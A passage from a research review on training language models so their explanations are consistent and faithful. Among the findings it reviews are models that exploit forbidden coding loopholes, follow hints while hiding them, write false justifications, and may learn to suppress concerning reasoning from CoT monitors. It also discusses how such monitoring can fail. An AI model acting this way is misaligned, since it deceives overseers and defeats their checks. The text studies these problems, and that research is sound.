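In the paper's illustration, step 2 produces the answer that penguins can fly, with the rationale that all birds can. The explanation is consistent but false, and none of the three steps would remove it.

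A language model simulates a user who reads an explanation and predicts the trained model's answers to related questions. The score is the share of answers that match the predictions. It rose from 66.7% to 73.3% on the four datasets used for training, a relative gain of 10.0%. On seven unseen datasets, it rose from 76.1% to 79.4%, which the researchers report as a relative gain of 4.5%.

These figures measure whether the model's answers to related questions fit its explanations, which is different from whether its decisions stay the same across equivalent questions. The score can rise without any decision changing if the model replaces a sweeping explanation with a more precise one that misleads the user less. But training sometimes changed decisions too. Asked whether one superhero film came after another, the model gave nearly the same explanation before and after training, citing release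 dates of 2014 and 2015. Its score rose from 0.06 to 0.95 because its answers to the related questions fitted those dates after training.

Chen and colleagues also scored answers to rephrased versions of the original questions, which comes closer to a flip test. The average score rose from 73.7% to 77.1%, but about half of that gain came from one biomedical dataset. The score barely changed or fell on three of the seven datasets, including a drop from 73.9% to 72.3% on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. The paper's text nevertheless describes an improvement on every dataset.

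Average accuracy rose by two to three percentage points, but it fell by about three to four points on three of the unseen datasets. When Llama 2 wrote its own training data without help from the stronger models, consistency on one dataset rose by 4.4% and accuracy fell by 5.4%.

### A reward for tone that moved decisions

Rewarding a model for the style of its rationale can disturb the decision that follows. In *LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making*, Cheng, Wang and Ghose (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, to approve or deny mortgage applications and explain its decisions to loan officers and applicants. Their system, LEXMA, writes private reasoning, then an explanation, then the decision.

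After learning to imitate explanations from GPT-5, the model goes through two rounds of GRPO. Each round trains a separate *adapter*, a small set of added parameters, and leaves the rest of the model fixed. The reward for the correctness adapter is 1 when the decision matches the lender's and 0 otherwise, and the prompts alternate between the two audiences. The reward for the tone adapter depends only on whether the explanation given to the applicant uses plain wording and polite phrases. Separate adapters should let a developer change the tone without changing the decisions.

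Tone training appears to have made the model approve more applications. Cheng and colleagues conclude that its decisions stayed stable, because its F1 score on applicant prompts was 0.893 both before and after the training. But F1 combines precision and recall, which moved in opposite directions. Precision, the share of the model's approvals that lenders had also approved, fell from 0.898 to 0.830. Recall, the share of lenders' approvals that the model reproduced, rose from 0.889 to 0.967. Lenders had approved about three-quarters of the applications, so these figures imply that the model's overall approval rate rose from about 75% to about 88%. Among applications that lenders had denied, its approval rate rose from about 30% to about 60%.

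At least 13% of the model's decisions must therefore have changed. The researchers tested the model without random sampling, so sampling can't explain the shift. The likely reason is that the model generates its decision with its own explanation already in context and the tone adapter still active. An encouraging letter may lead more naturally to an approval than to a denial.

LEXMA uses the tone adapter for applicants but not for officers. By the same arithmetic, at least one application in eight would be approved in the applicant's version and denied in the officer's. The main results do not compare the two versions case by case, so they do not show the full extent of the disagreement. The study is good evidence that a reward based only on the text can change decisions, but it does not substitute for copy C, because readability and politeness are different from coherence.

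### Rewarding consistency directly

A developer who wants steady decisions can also reward steadiness itself and leave rationales out. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make the general case for this. Ordinary training scores each response separately, so it cannot detect that a model gave one answer to a user who favoured it and another to a user who didn't. They propose a function φ that looks at a group of related inputs and the model's responses to them, and returns 0 if the responses fit together and −1 if they don't. Training then maximises

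ordinary objective + λ × average φ

where λ sets how much consistency counts. They argue that judging whether two responses agree is much easier than writing consistent responses, so existing models can do the judging. The paper offers a framework and no experiments of its own, but other researchers have tested particular versions of the idea.

Prabhune, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2025), in *Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization*, used GRPO on pairs of questions about jobs and investments that differed only in the user's gender. The reward is based on *entropy*, a measure of how varied the symbols in a text are. It is higher when a response has high entropy and when the responses to the male and female versions have similar entropy. After training, the average gap in entropy shrank from 0.06 to zero for jobs and from 0.21 to 0.03 for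 investments.

This is weak evidence of consistent advice. "Buy shares, not bonds" and "buy bonds, not shares" give opposite advice but have the same entropy, because they contain the same words. The original gaps were also not statistically significant (p = 0.07 and 0.16). Of the 51 questions in the results, three showed a significant gap before training and two did afterwards, and chance alone would produce two or three. The model had only 1 billion parameters.

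*Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) reports a stronger test, on systems that look up documents before they answer. The researchers had the model answer six paraphrases of each question, four times each. They rewarded each answer according to its average similarity, measured by shared words, to the answers for the other paraphrases. Comparing all 24 answers takes 480 comparisons per question, so the researchers sampled three comparisons for each answer, which reduced the total to 72. Where a correct answer was available, they could add a reward for matching it.

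They tried each reward alone and both together on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, using a model with 3 billion parameters. A second model judged whether answers to different paraphrases agreed:

| Training reward | Exactly correct (%) | Agreement across paraphrases (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.0 | 73.0 |
| Correctness | 54.0 | 75.0 |
| Consistency | 51.5 | 79.0 |
| Both | 60.0 | 81.8 |

Rewarding correctness alone made answers only slightly more stable, while adding the consistency reward raised agreement by a further 6.8 points. The missing experiment could use the same design, with a coherence reward in place of the consistency reward.

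The researchers also asked an 8-billion-parameter model to reason before answering, before training it with the consistency reward. This raised agreement on three of six datasets and lowered it on the other three. Training the model with the reward raised agreement on all six, by 6 to 24 points. The comparison is uneven because only one method involved training, but it gives little reason to expect that reasoning text alone will make answers more consistent.

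The method takes more computation than ordinary training because the model has to answer many versions of every question. Replacing word overlap with a measure better at recognising paraphrases barely changed agreement but raised the graphics processors' power use by 37%.

### Consistent but wrong

A reward for agreement favours whichever answer is already most common. Suppose a model gives a particular wrong answer 60% of the time and the right one 40% of the time, and that matching answers score 1 and different answers 0. The wrong answer then receives an average reward of 0.6 and the right one 0.4, so training makes the wrong answer even more common.

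The Capital One and University of Maryland researchers who ran the retrieval study reply that correct answers tend to recur across paraphrases, whereas invented ones vary. On TriviaQA, the consistency reward alone raised accuracy by 9.5 points, which supports their argument. On Natural Questions, which they used for longer answers, accuracy fell from 61% to 59%. Their argument works for scattered mistakes but not for systematic ones. If the invoice model marks a supplier down for its country however the covering note is worded, its decisions are already consistent, so the reward does not train it to change them.

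A model could also earn the reward by giving vague answers that suit every paraphrase. When the researchers had no correct answers to train on, they discouraged this by penalising the model for drifting too far from its original behaviour. They recommend watching for answers that share more words but agree less in meaning. This happened on Natural Questions after ordinary fine-tuning on reference answers, where word overlap rose from 14% to 37% while agreement in meaning fell from 53% to 36% and accuracy from 61% to 22%.

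They also argue that a consistently wrong model is preferable to one that is wrong in different ways, because it is more predictable. This is debatable, because someone who asks twice and gets different answers has a reason to check them, and a consistently wrong model removes that reason. Chen and colleagues found that inconsistent explanations were a weak sign of wrong answers, with a correlation between consistency and accuracy of about 0.10 before their training and 0.19 after it.

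Pres and colleagues acknowledge similar risks, including answers that avoid contradiction by committing to nothing, and rigidity on tasks where the context should change the response. They recommend combining consistency with an ordinary reward for helpful, specific answers, or limiting how far the model can drift. They also cite experiments by Africa and Mani, published the same year, in which consistency training amplified some specially built models' tendency to tell users what they wanted to hear.

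## Training that rewards explanations for how they read

The tone reward that disturbed LEXMA's mortgage decisions covered only plain wording and politeness. Developers more often use a reward model to score the whole response. The effect of training then depends on which features of a response raise its score.

### What raises a reward model's score

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, tested reward models that estimate how likely a worked solution to a maths problem is to be correct. They measured how much the scores changed when they altered the input. Deleting the problem and leaving only the solution generally affected the scores least. Changing the numbers in the problem, swapping in a different problem, or deleting half of the solution's steps affected them more.

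The researchers then had reward models pick the best of several solutions to each problem. The table shows the percentage of problems for which the picked solution was correct, averaged over four benchmarks. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote 16 solutions per problem, and a much weaker 1-billion-parameter Llama model wrote eight.

| What the reward model saw | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no selection) | 64.4 | 24.8 |
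| Problem and full solution | 66.5 | 35.2 |
| Full solution only | 66.1 | 32.2 |
| Problem and second half of solution | 65.5 | 32.2 |
| Problem and first half of solution | 64.6 | 32.6 |
| Wrong problem and full solution | 65.4 | 24.0 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models score solutions mainly on coherence and that the problem matters little. The table supports only part of this. Selection improved Qwen's results by only 2.1 points, so deleting the problem could not have reduced the gain by much. Selection improved Llama's results by 10.4 points, and deleting the problem removed 3 of them, as much as deleting half of the steps did. Substituting the wrong problem eliminated Llama's gain, so the reward model evidently does use the problem when it has one. Solutions also tend to restate the quantities they use, which may be why a reward model can work without the original problem.

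Even so, a solution can get most of its score for being complete, coherent and compatible with the problem. A rationale for flagging an invoice can have all these qualities regardless of why the model flagged it.

Faithful reasoning can also be rated lower than unfaithful reasoning. In *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) collected answers that three reasoning models had switched because of a cue, such as a Stanford professor's opinion. They sampled pairs of responses with the same question and final answer, one that acknowledged the cue's influence and one that did not. GPT-4o rated each response from 0 to 10 for how well it followed the user's instructions. Excluding ties, the response that omitted the influence was rated higher in 63% of pairs from the Gemini model and 71% from the Qwen model. A reward based only on the final answer would have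 been the same for both responses.

One of their examples suggests a reason. The question is which culture was once known as the temple-mound builders, and the professor favours the wrong answer, Hohokam. In the faithful response, the model says Mississippian seems to fit best but that it should respect the professor's choice, and answers Hohokam. In the unfaithful one, it simply asserts that the Hohokam were the temple-mound builders. The faithful response argues for one answer and gives another, so a reader scoring coherence would probably prefer the unfaithful one.

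Chua and Evans used GPT-4o in place of the reward models that developers use, which they could not access. Some of the prompts also told the model not to let the cue bias it, so GPT-4o could have fairly given low ratings to responses that admitted breaking this instruction. But the preference also appeared for cues without that instruction. Length could also explain the preference, since the response that omitted the influence was the shorter one in 69% to 82% of pairs, depending on the model. GPT-4o may therefore have penalized long, hesitant text rather than the acknowledgment itself, though training on its ratings would discourage acknowledgment either way.

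Chua and Evans suggest that this helps explain why DeepSeek's R1 acknowledged the professor's influence 59% of the time, while DeepSeek-V3, a conventional model with the same base, did so 7% of the time. DeepSeek trained R1 mainly on whether its final answers were correct. However, the two models differ in much more than their rewards. A Llama model trained to imitate R1's reasoning acknowledged the professor 48% of the time, while the ordinary version almost never did. Reasoning at length may therefore account for much of the difference between R1 and V3.

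### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Some reward models write out reasons before they choose between two responses, which lets researchers check the reasons as well as the choice. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, compared these reasons with those of human experts. GPT-5 split each expert's explanation into separate points, and the model being tested listed five reasons. Another model then matched the two lists, pairing each reason with at most one point. They call the share of the expert's points that the tested model found "rationale consistency".

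In one case, a user asked for advertisements of at most 100 characters each for a product called Tips. The expert preferred the second of two responses, mainly because the first exceeded the limit and didn't name the product. OpenAI's o3 chose the same response after checking the length and noticing that the first response omitted the name. The smaller o3-mini also chose it, but its reasons were that the response had the heading "Under 100 Characters" and labelled each option clearly. o3 found three of the expert's four points, while o3-mini found none. Across the whole test, the two models had similar accuracy, but o3-mini's rationale score was almost 50% lower. The best of the 19 models found only about 40% of the experts' points.

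Wang and colleagues then trained Qwen models as judges with GRPO. One version earned a reward only for the correct verdict. The other earned

reward = match with the expert's reasons × correctness of the verdict

where correctness is 1 or 0. A right verdict with a match of 0.3 earns 0.3, and a wrong verdict earns nothing however good its reasons are. During training, both versions learned to choose the right response about equally well, but their reasons diverged:

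| | Before training | Verdict only | Verdict and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of experts' points found | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| Reasons citing specific evidence (%) | 94 | 45 | 99 |

Under the verdict-only reward, generic remarks such as "Response B is more detailed" replaced many of the specific criticisms. The combined reward also produced better judges. On two outside benchmarks, the larger model averaged 84.6% accuracy with the combined reward and 80.3% with the verdict-only reward. When the researchers used each judge to train another model, that model's score on a creative-writing test rose from 41% to 69% with the combined-reward judge and to 62% with the verdict-only judge.

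Reasons and verdict disagreed in 0.9% of outputs when the researchers multiplied the two rewards, compared with 16.5% when they added them. When they rewarded reasons alone, the judge gave verdicts that contradicted its reasons.

The combined reward still scores text, so a judge could learn to list the reasons experts usually give while basing its verdict on something else. Wang and colleagues use "deceptive alignment" to describe correct verdicts with poor reasons, but their score measures agreement with experts and does not test what caused the verdict. The gain in accuracy is indirect evidence that the reasons have some influence on the verdict, since the judge writes them first. The method is also expensive because it requires experts to write down their reasons.

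### Rewarding plausible rationales directly

Ramnath, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring Self-Rationalizers with Multi-Reward Distillation*, rewarded the qualities of a good rationale one by one. Their method, MaRio, starts with a small model of 0.7 billion parameters that has learned to imitate rationales from GPT-3. The model writes a rationale and then an answer, and four automatic scores follow:

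- *Plausibility* is a separate model's rating, from 0 to 1, of whether the rationale makes sense as a statement about the world.
- *Diversity* measures how little the text repeats itself. It multiplies together the fractions of two-, three- and four-word sequences that are unique.
- *Consistency* is how much the rationale helps other models to reach the correct answer. If one model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5 from the question alone, and another gives it 0.8 from the question and rationale, the score is 0.3.
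- *Correctness* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

MaRio sorts the outputs into groups by score and puts the group's marker in front of each output, so that the model learns which kind of text goes with which marker. To get good rationales later, the researchers supply the markers for the highest scores.

When annotators compared MaRio's rationales with those from imitation alone on five sets of questions, most preferred only MaRio's in 67% to 83% of cases. Accuracy rose by 1.5 to 9 percentage points. MaRio was also 0.2 to 3.5 points more accurate than a version that kept only outputs with correct answers and ignored the quality of the rationale. This resembles the comparison between copies B and C in the ideal experiment, although the two methods also use their scores differently. Higher accuracy does not show that decisions stay the same when someone rewords a question.

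The main criticism of these rewards is that other models and formulas compute them without reference to what drove the decision. Ramnath and colleagues describe the qualities they chose as "agnostic of the actual prediction". The consistency score uses the correct answer in place of the model's own. For example, one question is whether bread or cake has less resistance to a bread knife, and the correct answer is bread. If the model writes a good argument for bread and then answers cake, the argument still gets a high consistency score, while an accurate account of why the model chose cake would get a low one. The correctness reward discourages such mismatches, but it does not measure whether a correct answer came from the stated reason. The annotators' preferences are therefore good evidence that the explanations are plausible, but no evidence that they are faithful.

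The researchers also ran into reward hacking when they tried to reward factual accuracy. They asked a larger model whether each rationale was factually correct and used its probability of "yes" as the score. When asked whether a snow leopard can swim, the small model wrote "The snow leopard is a cat" twice, which is true but doesn't help answer the question. Adding the diversity reward stopped the repetition but produced incomplete rationales, such as a definition of hypothermia when asked whether someone on Venus would be likely to suffer from it.

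### When the prompt contains forbidden help

Ferreira and colleagues measured how a reward model's scores affect faithfulness. They built two settings in which the prompt contains useful information and an instruction not to use it.

In "Math Book", the model answers a multiple-choice algebra problem. The prompt includes a small book of three problems with solutions to two of them, including the one the model has to solve, but the model is instructed not to use the solutions. In "BiasQA", the model fills a gap in a sentence with a male or female pronoun and is instructed not to rely on stereotypes about who does which job. One sentence is about a client who calls a toolmaker after hearing a good review.

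The researchers ran each question again without the forbidden information. In Math Book, they replaced the solution with one for an unrelated problem. In BiasQA, they replaced the profession with a neutral term such as "person". If the original prompt produces more correct or more stereotyped answers than the altered one, the forbidden information probably influenced the model, and faithful reasoning should acknowledge that influence correspondingly often. A second model, Llama 3.3 70B, judged whether the reasoning acknowledged it.

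The reward model's penalty for acknowledging the solution depends on the instruction. When the researchers removed the ban from the prompt, correct answers scored highly whether or not they mentioned the book. So the penalty seems to fall on visible disobedience, which a developer might well want to discourage. But an answer that breaks the ban without mentioning the book looks the same as one that obeys it.

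To isolate the reward model's effect, Ferreira and colleagues first used it for selection without any training. Llama 3.1 8B wrote 16 responses to each question, and a 27-billion-parameter reward model picked the one with the highest score. All figures are percentages:

| | One response | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Math Book: correct, solution present | 75.2 | 93.6 |
| Math Book: correct, solution absent | 56.4 | 78.6 |
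| Math Book: acknowledged the solution | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| BiasQA: stereotyped, profession present | 56.7 | 72.4 |
| BiasQA: stereotyped, profession absent | 49.1 | 51.5 |
| BiasQA: acknowledged a stereotype | 23.3 | 30.3 |

The rise in accuracy from 75.2% to 93.6% in Math Book does not by itself show that the selected answers relied more on the solution. Accuracy rose even more without the solution, because the reward model is good at picking correct answers, so the gap between the two conditions shrank from 18.8 to 15.0 points. But there were also fewer mistakes left for the solution to prevent, and its gain as a share of the answers that were wrong without it grew from 43% to 70%. The fall in acknowledgment amounts to two or three of the 254 test questions. The solution clearly kept a large influence on the selected answers, which almost never mentioned it.

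The BiasQA result is stronger. The gap between the two conditions grew from 7.6 to 20.9 points, so selection favoured answers that the profession had influenced. Acknowledgment rose by only 7 points, and this measure is less reliable here than in Math Book. Llama 3.3 70B's labels matched the researchers' on 79% of a sample, compared with 95% in Math Book, and the model tended to mark acknowledgments that were not there.

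### Training on the reward model's preferences

Ferreira and colleagues then trained the model with DPO. For each question they sampled ten responses and used the reward model's highest-scoring one as the preferred response and its lowest-scoring one as the dispreferred response. With the 27-billion-parameter reward model, the gap in accuracy in Math Book grew from 18.1 to 23.9 points, while acknowledgment when the solution was present rose only from 1.6% to 4.3%. The gap in stereotyped answers in BiasQA grew from 4.8 to 17.6 points, while acknowledgment when the profession was present stayed at about 26%.

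They also compared individual pairs of responses. They counted a response as unfaithful if its answer was correct or stereotyped only when the forbidden information was present and its reasoning did not acknowledge that information. After training, the share of unfaithful responses rose from 24.8% to 27.2% in Math Book and from 13.7% to 20.8% in BiasQA. With a smaller reward model, the share rose only to 25.7% in Math Book and fell to 13.2% in BiasQA, so the effect depends on the reward model.

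Some of the responses in this count probably reflect ordinary instability. In BiasQA before training, 13.7% of answers were stereotyped only with the profession present and had no acknowledgment. But the overall share of stereotyped answers was only 4.8 points higher with the profession than without it, so at least 8.9% of answers must have been stereotyped only when the profession was absent. A stereotype about the profession can hardly explain those answers. Swapping a word evidently makes some answers flip in either direction, and the count includes unacknowledged flips toward the stereotype as hidden influence.

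The experiment also doesn't show how much of the harm comes from scoring the explanation, because the reward models scored whole responses, including the answers. A reward for correct answers alone could also teach a model to copy from the book. Training another copy on pairs ranked only by correctness would separate the two effects, much as copy B does in the ideal experiment.

### Telling the reward model what changed the answer

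When the forbidden information changed an answer, Ferreira and colleagues add a sentence such as "I acknowledge that I used the SOLUTIONS part of the MATH BOOK" to the response before scoring it, so that the reward model's input includes this fact.

There were two rules for adding the sentence. The broad rule adds it whenever the answer differs with and without the forbidden information. The narrow rule adds it only when the answer is correct or stereotyped with that information but not without it. In best-of-16 selection, the narrow rule closed 41% of the gap between the two conditions in Math Book and 71% in BiasQA, while the broad rule closed 9% and 32%. Adding the sentence to every response did little, so the benefit came from the information the sentence conveyed, not its wording.

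The table gives the percentage of unfaithful responses before DPO, after ordinary DPO, and after DPO with the narrow rule. "Majority" means the most common result across 16 samples.

| | Before | 27B reward model | 27B with rule | 8B reward model | 8B with rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math Book, single response | 24.8 | 27.2 | 23.6 | 25.7 | 22.8 |
| Math Book, majority | 27.2 | 33.9 | 32.5 | 34.0 | 31.6 |
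| BiasQA, single response | 13.7 | 20.8 | 12.3 | 13.2 | 7.4 |
| BiasQA, majority | 14.1 | 25.0 | 11.7 | 9.8 | 3.9 |

The narrow rule lowered the share in every row, by a lot in BiasQA but only a little in Math Book. For majority answers in Math Book, the model was still less faithful than before any training.

In Math Book, the penalty may be too small to outweigh the value of a correct answer, as in the earlier example of a penalised cue. The check also compares single samples, so a lucky guess made without the solution hides the solution's influence.

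The researchers add the sentence whether or not the reasoning already acknowledges using the forbidden information, so the remedy discourages use of that information more than it encourages honest reporting. Acknowledgment in Math Book therefore stayed below 6% after every version of DPO. This may be acceptable if nobody should use the information, but the remedy would not help a developer who wants an invoice model to report every factor it used, including permitted ones.

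Developers would also need to know in advance which information to remove, how to remove it without changing anything else and, for the narrow rule, which answer it favours. Deleting a solution from a prompt is easy, but a supplier's country is harder to remove because a covering note can hint at it in many ways. Ferreira and colleagues suggest having one model find protected details and another rewrite the input without them, but have not yet tried this. In a small test on programming questions, models trained with the narrow rule in Math Book relied less on a supplied solution in three of four comparisons, by about two percentage points each.

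### Training on answers alone

If scoring the text is the problem, developers could score only the answers. Anthropic tested this in 2025 as part of its study of hints, which had found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged a hint in 25% of the cases where the hint had influenced its answer. The researchers suspected that harder tasks would force a model to rely on its written reasoning and so make the reasoning more faithful. They trained an earlier version of the same model on difficult maths and coding problems, rewarding only correct results.

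At first, the model's acknowledgment of hints rose by a relative 63% on one set of questions and 41% on another. It then levelled off at 28% and 20%, respectively, despite much more training. So a reward that did not depend on the text made the reasoning somewhat more faithful, but the model still did not mention most of the hints that influenced it.

In another experiment, Anthropic rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The models learned to follow the hint on more than 99% of prompts, but in most test settings they acknowledged doing so less than 2% of the time. Instead, they often wrote a false argument for the wrong answer. For example, when a hint pointed to "fish" in a question about what raises cancer risk, one model argued at length for that answer. The reward, as described, did not favour such arguments, so models can reason unfaithfully without being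 rewarded for convincing text. The habit of defending an answer may come from earlier training.

Anthropic also found that unfaithful reasoning was longer on average than faithful reasoning, whereas Chua and Evans found that the shorter response was usually the unfaithful one. The two findings may be compatible. Chua and Evans compared responses to the same question, while Anthropic averaged over different questions and found less faithfulness on harder ones, which probably also take longer to answer. In that case, penalising length could still favour omissions, even if long reasoning is less faithful overall.

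Even when a reward ignores the wording of a model's reasoning, other parts of training can affect that wording. Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK AI Security Institute, trained models in a coding environment with loopholes that the prompt told them not to exploit, and the models learned to exploit them anyway. The reasoning became unfaithful in a run with a penalty for drifting from the original model's text, but stayed faithful in a run without it. The penalty may have kept the reasoning close to the original model's innocent account while the reward changed the code. With only two runs, this is a hypothesis to test, but it matters because developers often use such penalties to prevent reward hacking.

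### Reasoning that companies graded by accident

Most evidence from the training of released models comes from mistakes. In 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally graded chains of thought during reinforcement learning. Its policy is to avoid this, because a model rewarded for well-behaved reasoning may learn to leave out thoughts that reveal misbehavior. A new automated system found that the error had affected GPT-5.4 Thinking, the Instant models from version 5.1 to 5.4, and the mini models of versions 5.3 and 5.4, but not GPT-5.5.

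OpenAI found no clear reduction in *monitorability*, which is how well someone reading the reasoning can detect misbehaviour. Monitorability is a less demanding standard than faithfulness, since reasoning can reveal a plan to cheat without fully explaining an answer. OpenAI said it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure.

OpenAI shared a draft with Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and revised it in response to criticism. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* describes the evidence. OpenAI compared graders with and without access to the reasoning and found no easily measured difference in the rewards they gave. It also tracked a monitorability score through the affected stages of training, and the score stayed fairly constant. OpenAI reran the training for GPT-5.4 Instant, but not for GPT-5.4 Thinking,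 and again found no effect on the score. It also ran experiments that deliberately put pressure on the reasoning, and found that several properties of the text did not change. All but one of these experiments involved more affected samples than any of the released models had.

The reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis and judged that the evidence removed about 80% of the concern that the disclosure would otherwise have caused. The remaining concern is about rare but important statements. If a model mentioned a dangerous goal in 0.1% of its reasoning texts and graders penalized only those texts, the penalty would fall on about 15 training runs in a million, because the affected graders scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's runs. (The review's figure is ten times too high.) Over a very large training process, the model might still learn to stop mentioning the goal, while its general monitorability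 score stayed the same. The reviewer saw perhaps a 3% chance that the accident had made the models suppress concerning thoughts of this kind.

Anthropic had made similar mistakes. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* cites Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which reports that a technical error exposed the reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview to the reward function in about 8% of training episodes. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier error had exposed less than 0.01% of samples for Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of training, and Anthropic had also exposed the reasoning of Opus 4 because its priorities on the matter were unclear. The post praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding the problem, but OpenAI later disclosed its own mistakes, which suggests that outsiders cannot easily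 tell from a model's behaviour whether its developer has graded the reasoning.

Redwood Research suspects that these accidents are not the main influence on how Claude models reason. Models do not sharply separate their reasoning from their final output, so rewarding only the polish of the explanation a user sees may still change the reasoning that comes before it. Later models can also inherit habits by imitating text from earlier ones.

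### Why weak exposure says little about a strong reward

A grader that accidentally sees a model's reasoning influences that reasoning only to the extent that seeing it changes the grades. The reviewer at Redwood Research points out that two graders with slightly different instructions might disagree 3% of the time. If seeing the reasoning changed the grade in another 1% of cases, OpenAI's comparison would probably not have detected it.

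A rough calculation shows how much weaker this accident is than a deliberate reward. Suppose a company trains a model on 10 million episodes, graders see the reasoning in 1.5% of them, and the reasoning contributes 1% as much to the variation in reward as everything else together. If the effect of training grows in proportion to both the number of episodes and the reasoning's contribution, as the reviewer assumes, the accident is equivalent to 10,000,000 × 0.015 × 0.01 = 1,500 episodes in which the reasoning alone determines the reward. A company that deliberately based half of the variation in every reward on how convincing the reasoning was would apply the equivalent of 5 million such episodes, more than 3,000 times as many. Finding no effect at 1,500 episodes leaves open whether 5 million would have a large effect or none.

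The calculation can also mislead in the other direction. The reviewer thinks OpenAI's real training was so large that even a tiny fraction of it may exceed the training in most published experiments, but the company keeps the scale confidential. Weak pressure could therefore have done some harm that the monitorability score missed. The reviewer suggests that a more informative figure would be the average difference between grades given with and without access to the reasoning, divided by the normal spread of grades.

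The accidents also differed from training a model to write convincing rationales, as MaRio does, which rewards coherence and persuasiveness in every episode. The graders in the accidents saw the reasoning while scoring other things, and nothing in the published account suggests that anyone had asked them to reward those qualities. OpenAI says its earlier research showed that directly rewarding reasoning can teach a model to hide misbehaviour, and it has kept its policy against the practice despite finding no clear harm from the accidents.

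## Training that rewards agreement between rationale and decision

A rationale can read well and still fail to support the decision that comes with it. Some researchers therefore train models so that their rationales and decisions agree, since most explanations must agree with the decision to be faithful. Developers can measure this agreement without knowing what caused the decision. That makes agreement easy to reward, but it also means the reward can favor a rationale that doesn't reflect the actual cause.

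### Reasons that fit both verdicts

In Zhao and Daumé's hotel-review example, GPT-4 cites "a lot of positive language" to justify both "truthful" and "deceptive", so a reader who saw only the explanation could not tell which verdict it supported. Someone who asks why a model called a review deceptive wants to know why it didn't call the review truthful, and citing positive language doesn't explain that if the model would have cited it for either verdict.

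Zhao and Daumé turn this idea into a score. Let q be the question, a the model's decision, not-a the opposite decision, and e the explanation. Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a belief, gives

odds of a after reading e = odds of a before × P(e | q, a) / P(e | q, not-a)

The fraction compares how likely the model is to write e in defence of its decision with how likely it is to write e in defence of the opposite. If e fits both equally well, the fraction is 1 and the odds stay the same. The score is the logarithm of this fraction, so

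score = log-odds of a after reading e − log-odds of a before

Suppose the invoice model is 80% confident that it should flag an invoice. Its odds are 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.39. If reading its own explanation raises its confidence to 90%, the odds become 9 to 1, with a logarithm of 2.20, and the score is the difference, about +0.81. If the explanation lowers its confidence to 70%, the score is about −0.54. The model would still flag the invoice at 70%, even though its explanation counts against doing so.

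Zhao and Daumé call an explanation inconsistent if it scores below 0 and, following earlier work on weighing evidence, consistent if it scores above 2. A score of 2 would raise the invoice model's probability from 80% to about 97%.

They measured the change in confidence rather than directly comparing the probabilities of the explanation's text, because probabilities for long texts are less reliable and depend on length. The two methods give the same result only if the model's probabilities obey Bayes' rule from one prompt to the next, which is not guaranteed.

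### What happened when the score became a reward

Zhao and Daumé tested Mistral, Llama-2 and Yi-1.5 models with 7 to 13 billion parameters on hotel reviews from TripAdvisor and product reviews from Amazon. They first fine-tuned the models to tell truthful reviews from deceptive ones. Scores were below 0 for 62% of explanations from Yi-1.5, 75% from Llama-2 and 86% from Mistral.

The score can catch a model copying a reason that does not match how it decides, as Mistral apparently did in one of these explanations. The prompt contained a sample explanation that counted a reviewer's suggestion of another hotel as a sign of truthfulness. Mistral used almost the same words to explain why a different review was truthful. But it tends to associate such suggestions with deceptive reviews, so the explanation scored −2.7.

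However, the overall shares probably overstate the problem. A fine-tuned model may be almost certain before it reads an explanation, so its confidence can fall much further than it can rise. Mistral's average score on the product reviews was −6.5, which corresponds, for example, to a drop from 99.9% to 60%, but a model at 60% still favours its original verdict. The fine-tuning also used reviews without explanations, so the unfamiliar format alone may have lowered the models' confidence. Scoring irrelevant text in place of the explanations would measure this effect.

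For the training, the researchers sampled 80 explanations of each verdict and ran DPO on pairs from the top and bottom of the ranking. They then tested faithfulness with a form of simulatability. A student model learned from 10 or 20 reviews, each with the original model's verdict and explanation, and then predicted that model's verdicts on new reviews without seeing any explanations. The table shows the results before and after DPO:

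| | Mistral | Llama-2 | Yi-1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement score, hotels | −5.6 → −0.5 | −3.9 → 2.7 | 1.3 → 5.1 |
| Agreement score, products | −6.5 → −3.7 | −4.4 → −1.8 | −1.7 → 0.1 |
| Student's F1, hotels | 66.2 → 69.8 | 58.3 → 63.4 | 66.0 → 70.9 |
| Student's F1, products | 85.2 → 86.7 | 89.2 → 91.6 | 75.5 → 85.2 |

The paper reports that agreement improved by 43.1% to 292.3% and faithfulness by up to 9.7%. The percentages for agreement are misleading because they depend on how far the starting score was from zero. The 292.3% is a rise of 3.8 from a starting score of 1.3, while Llama-2's larger rise of 6.6 is only 169%. After training, the average explanation still lowered the model's confidence in three of the six cases.

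The gains in faithfulness, 1.5 to 9.7 points of F1, are on a different scale from the gains in agreement. But the two did not rise together, although one would expect them to if better agreement were producing better faithfulness. The smallest rise in agreement, Yi-1.5's on product reviews, came with the largest gain for the student. That gain is also the noisiest; with 10 training examples, the student's F1 went from 68.0 ± 11.8 to 81.9 ± 8.1.

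A more basic weakness of the student test is that the fine-tuned models had F1 scores of 93% to 94%, so a student could predict their verdicts well just by learning to spot fake reviews. Explanations that teach this skill would help the student whether or not they describe how the original model decides. Swapping in another model's explanations, as Mayne and colleagues did, would help separate the benefit of learning the task from the benefit of learning how the model decides. The researchers also had to keep the training sets tiny, because with more examples the student learns enough from the verdicts alone. Mayne and colleagues similarly found that much of a model's behaviour can be learned from its inputs and outputs without explanations.

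### Repeating the answer

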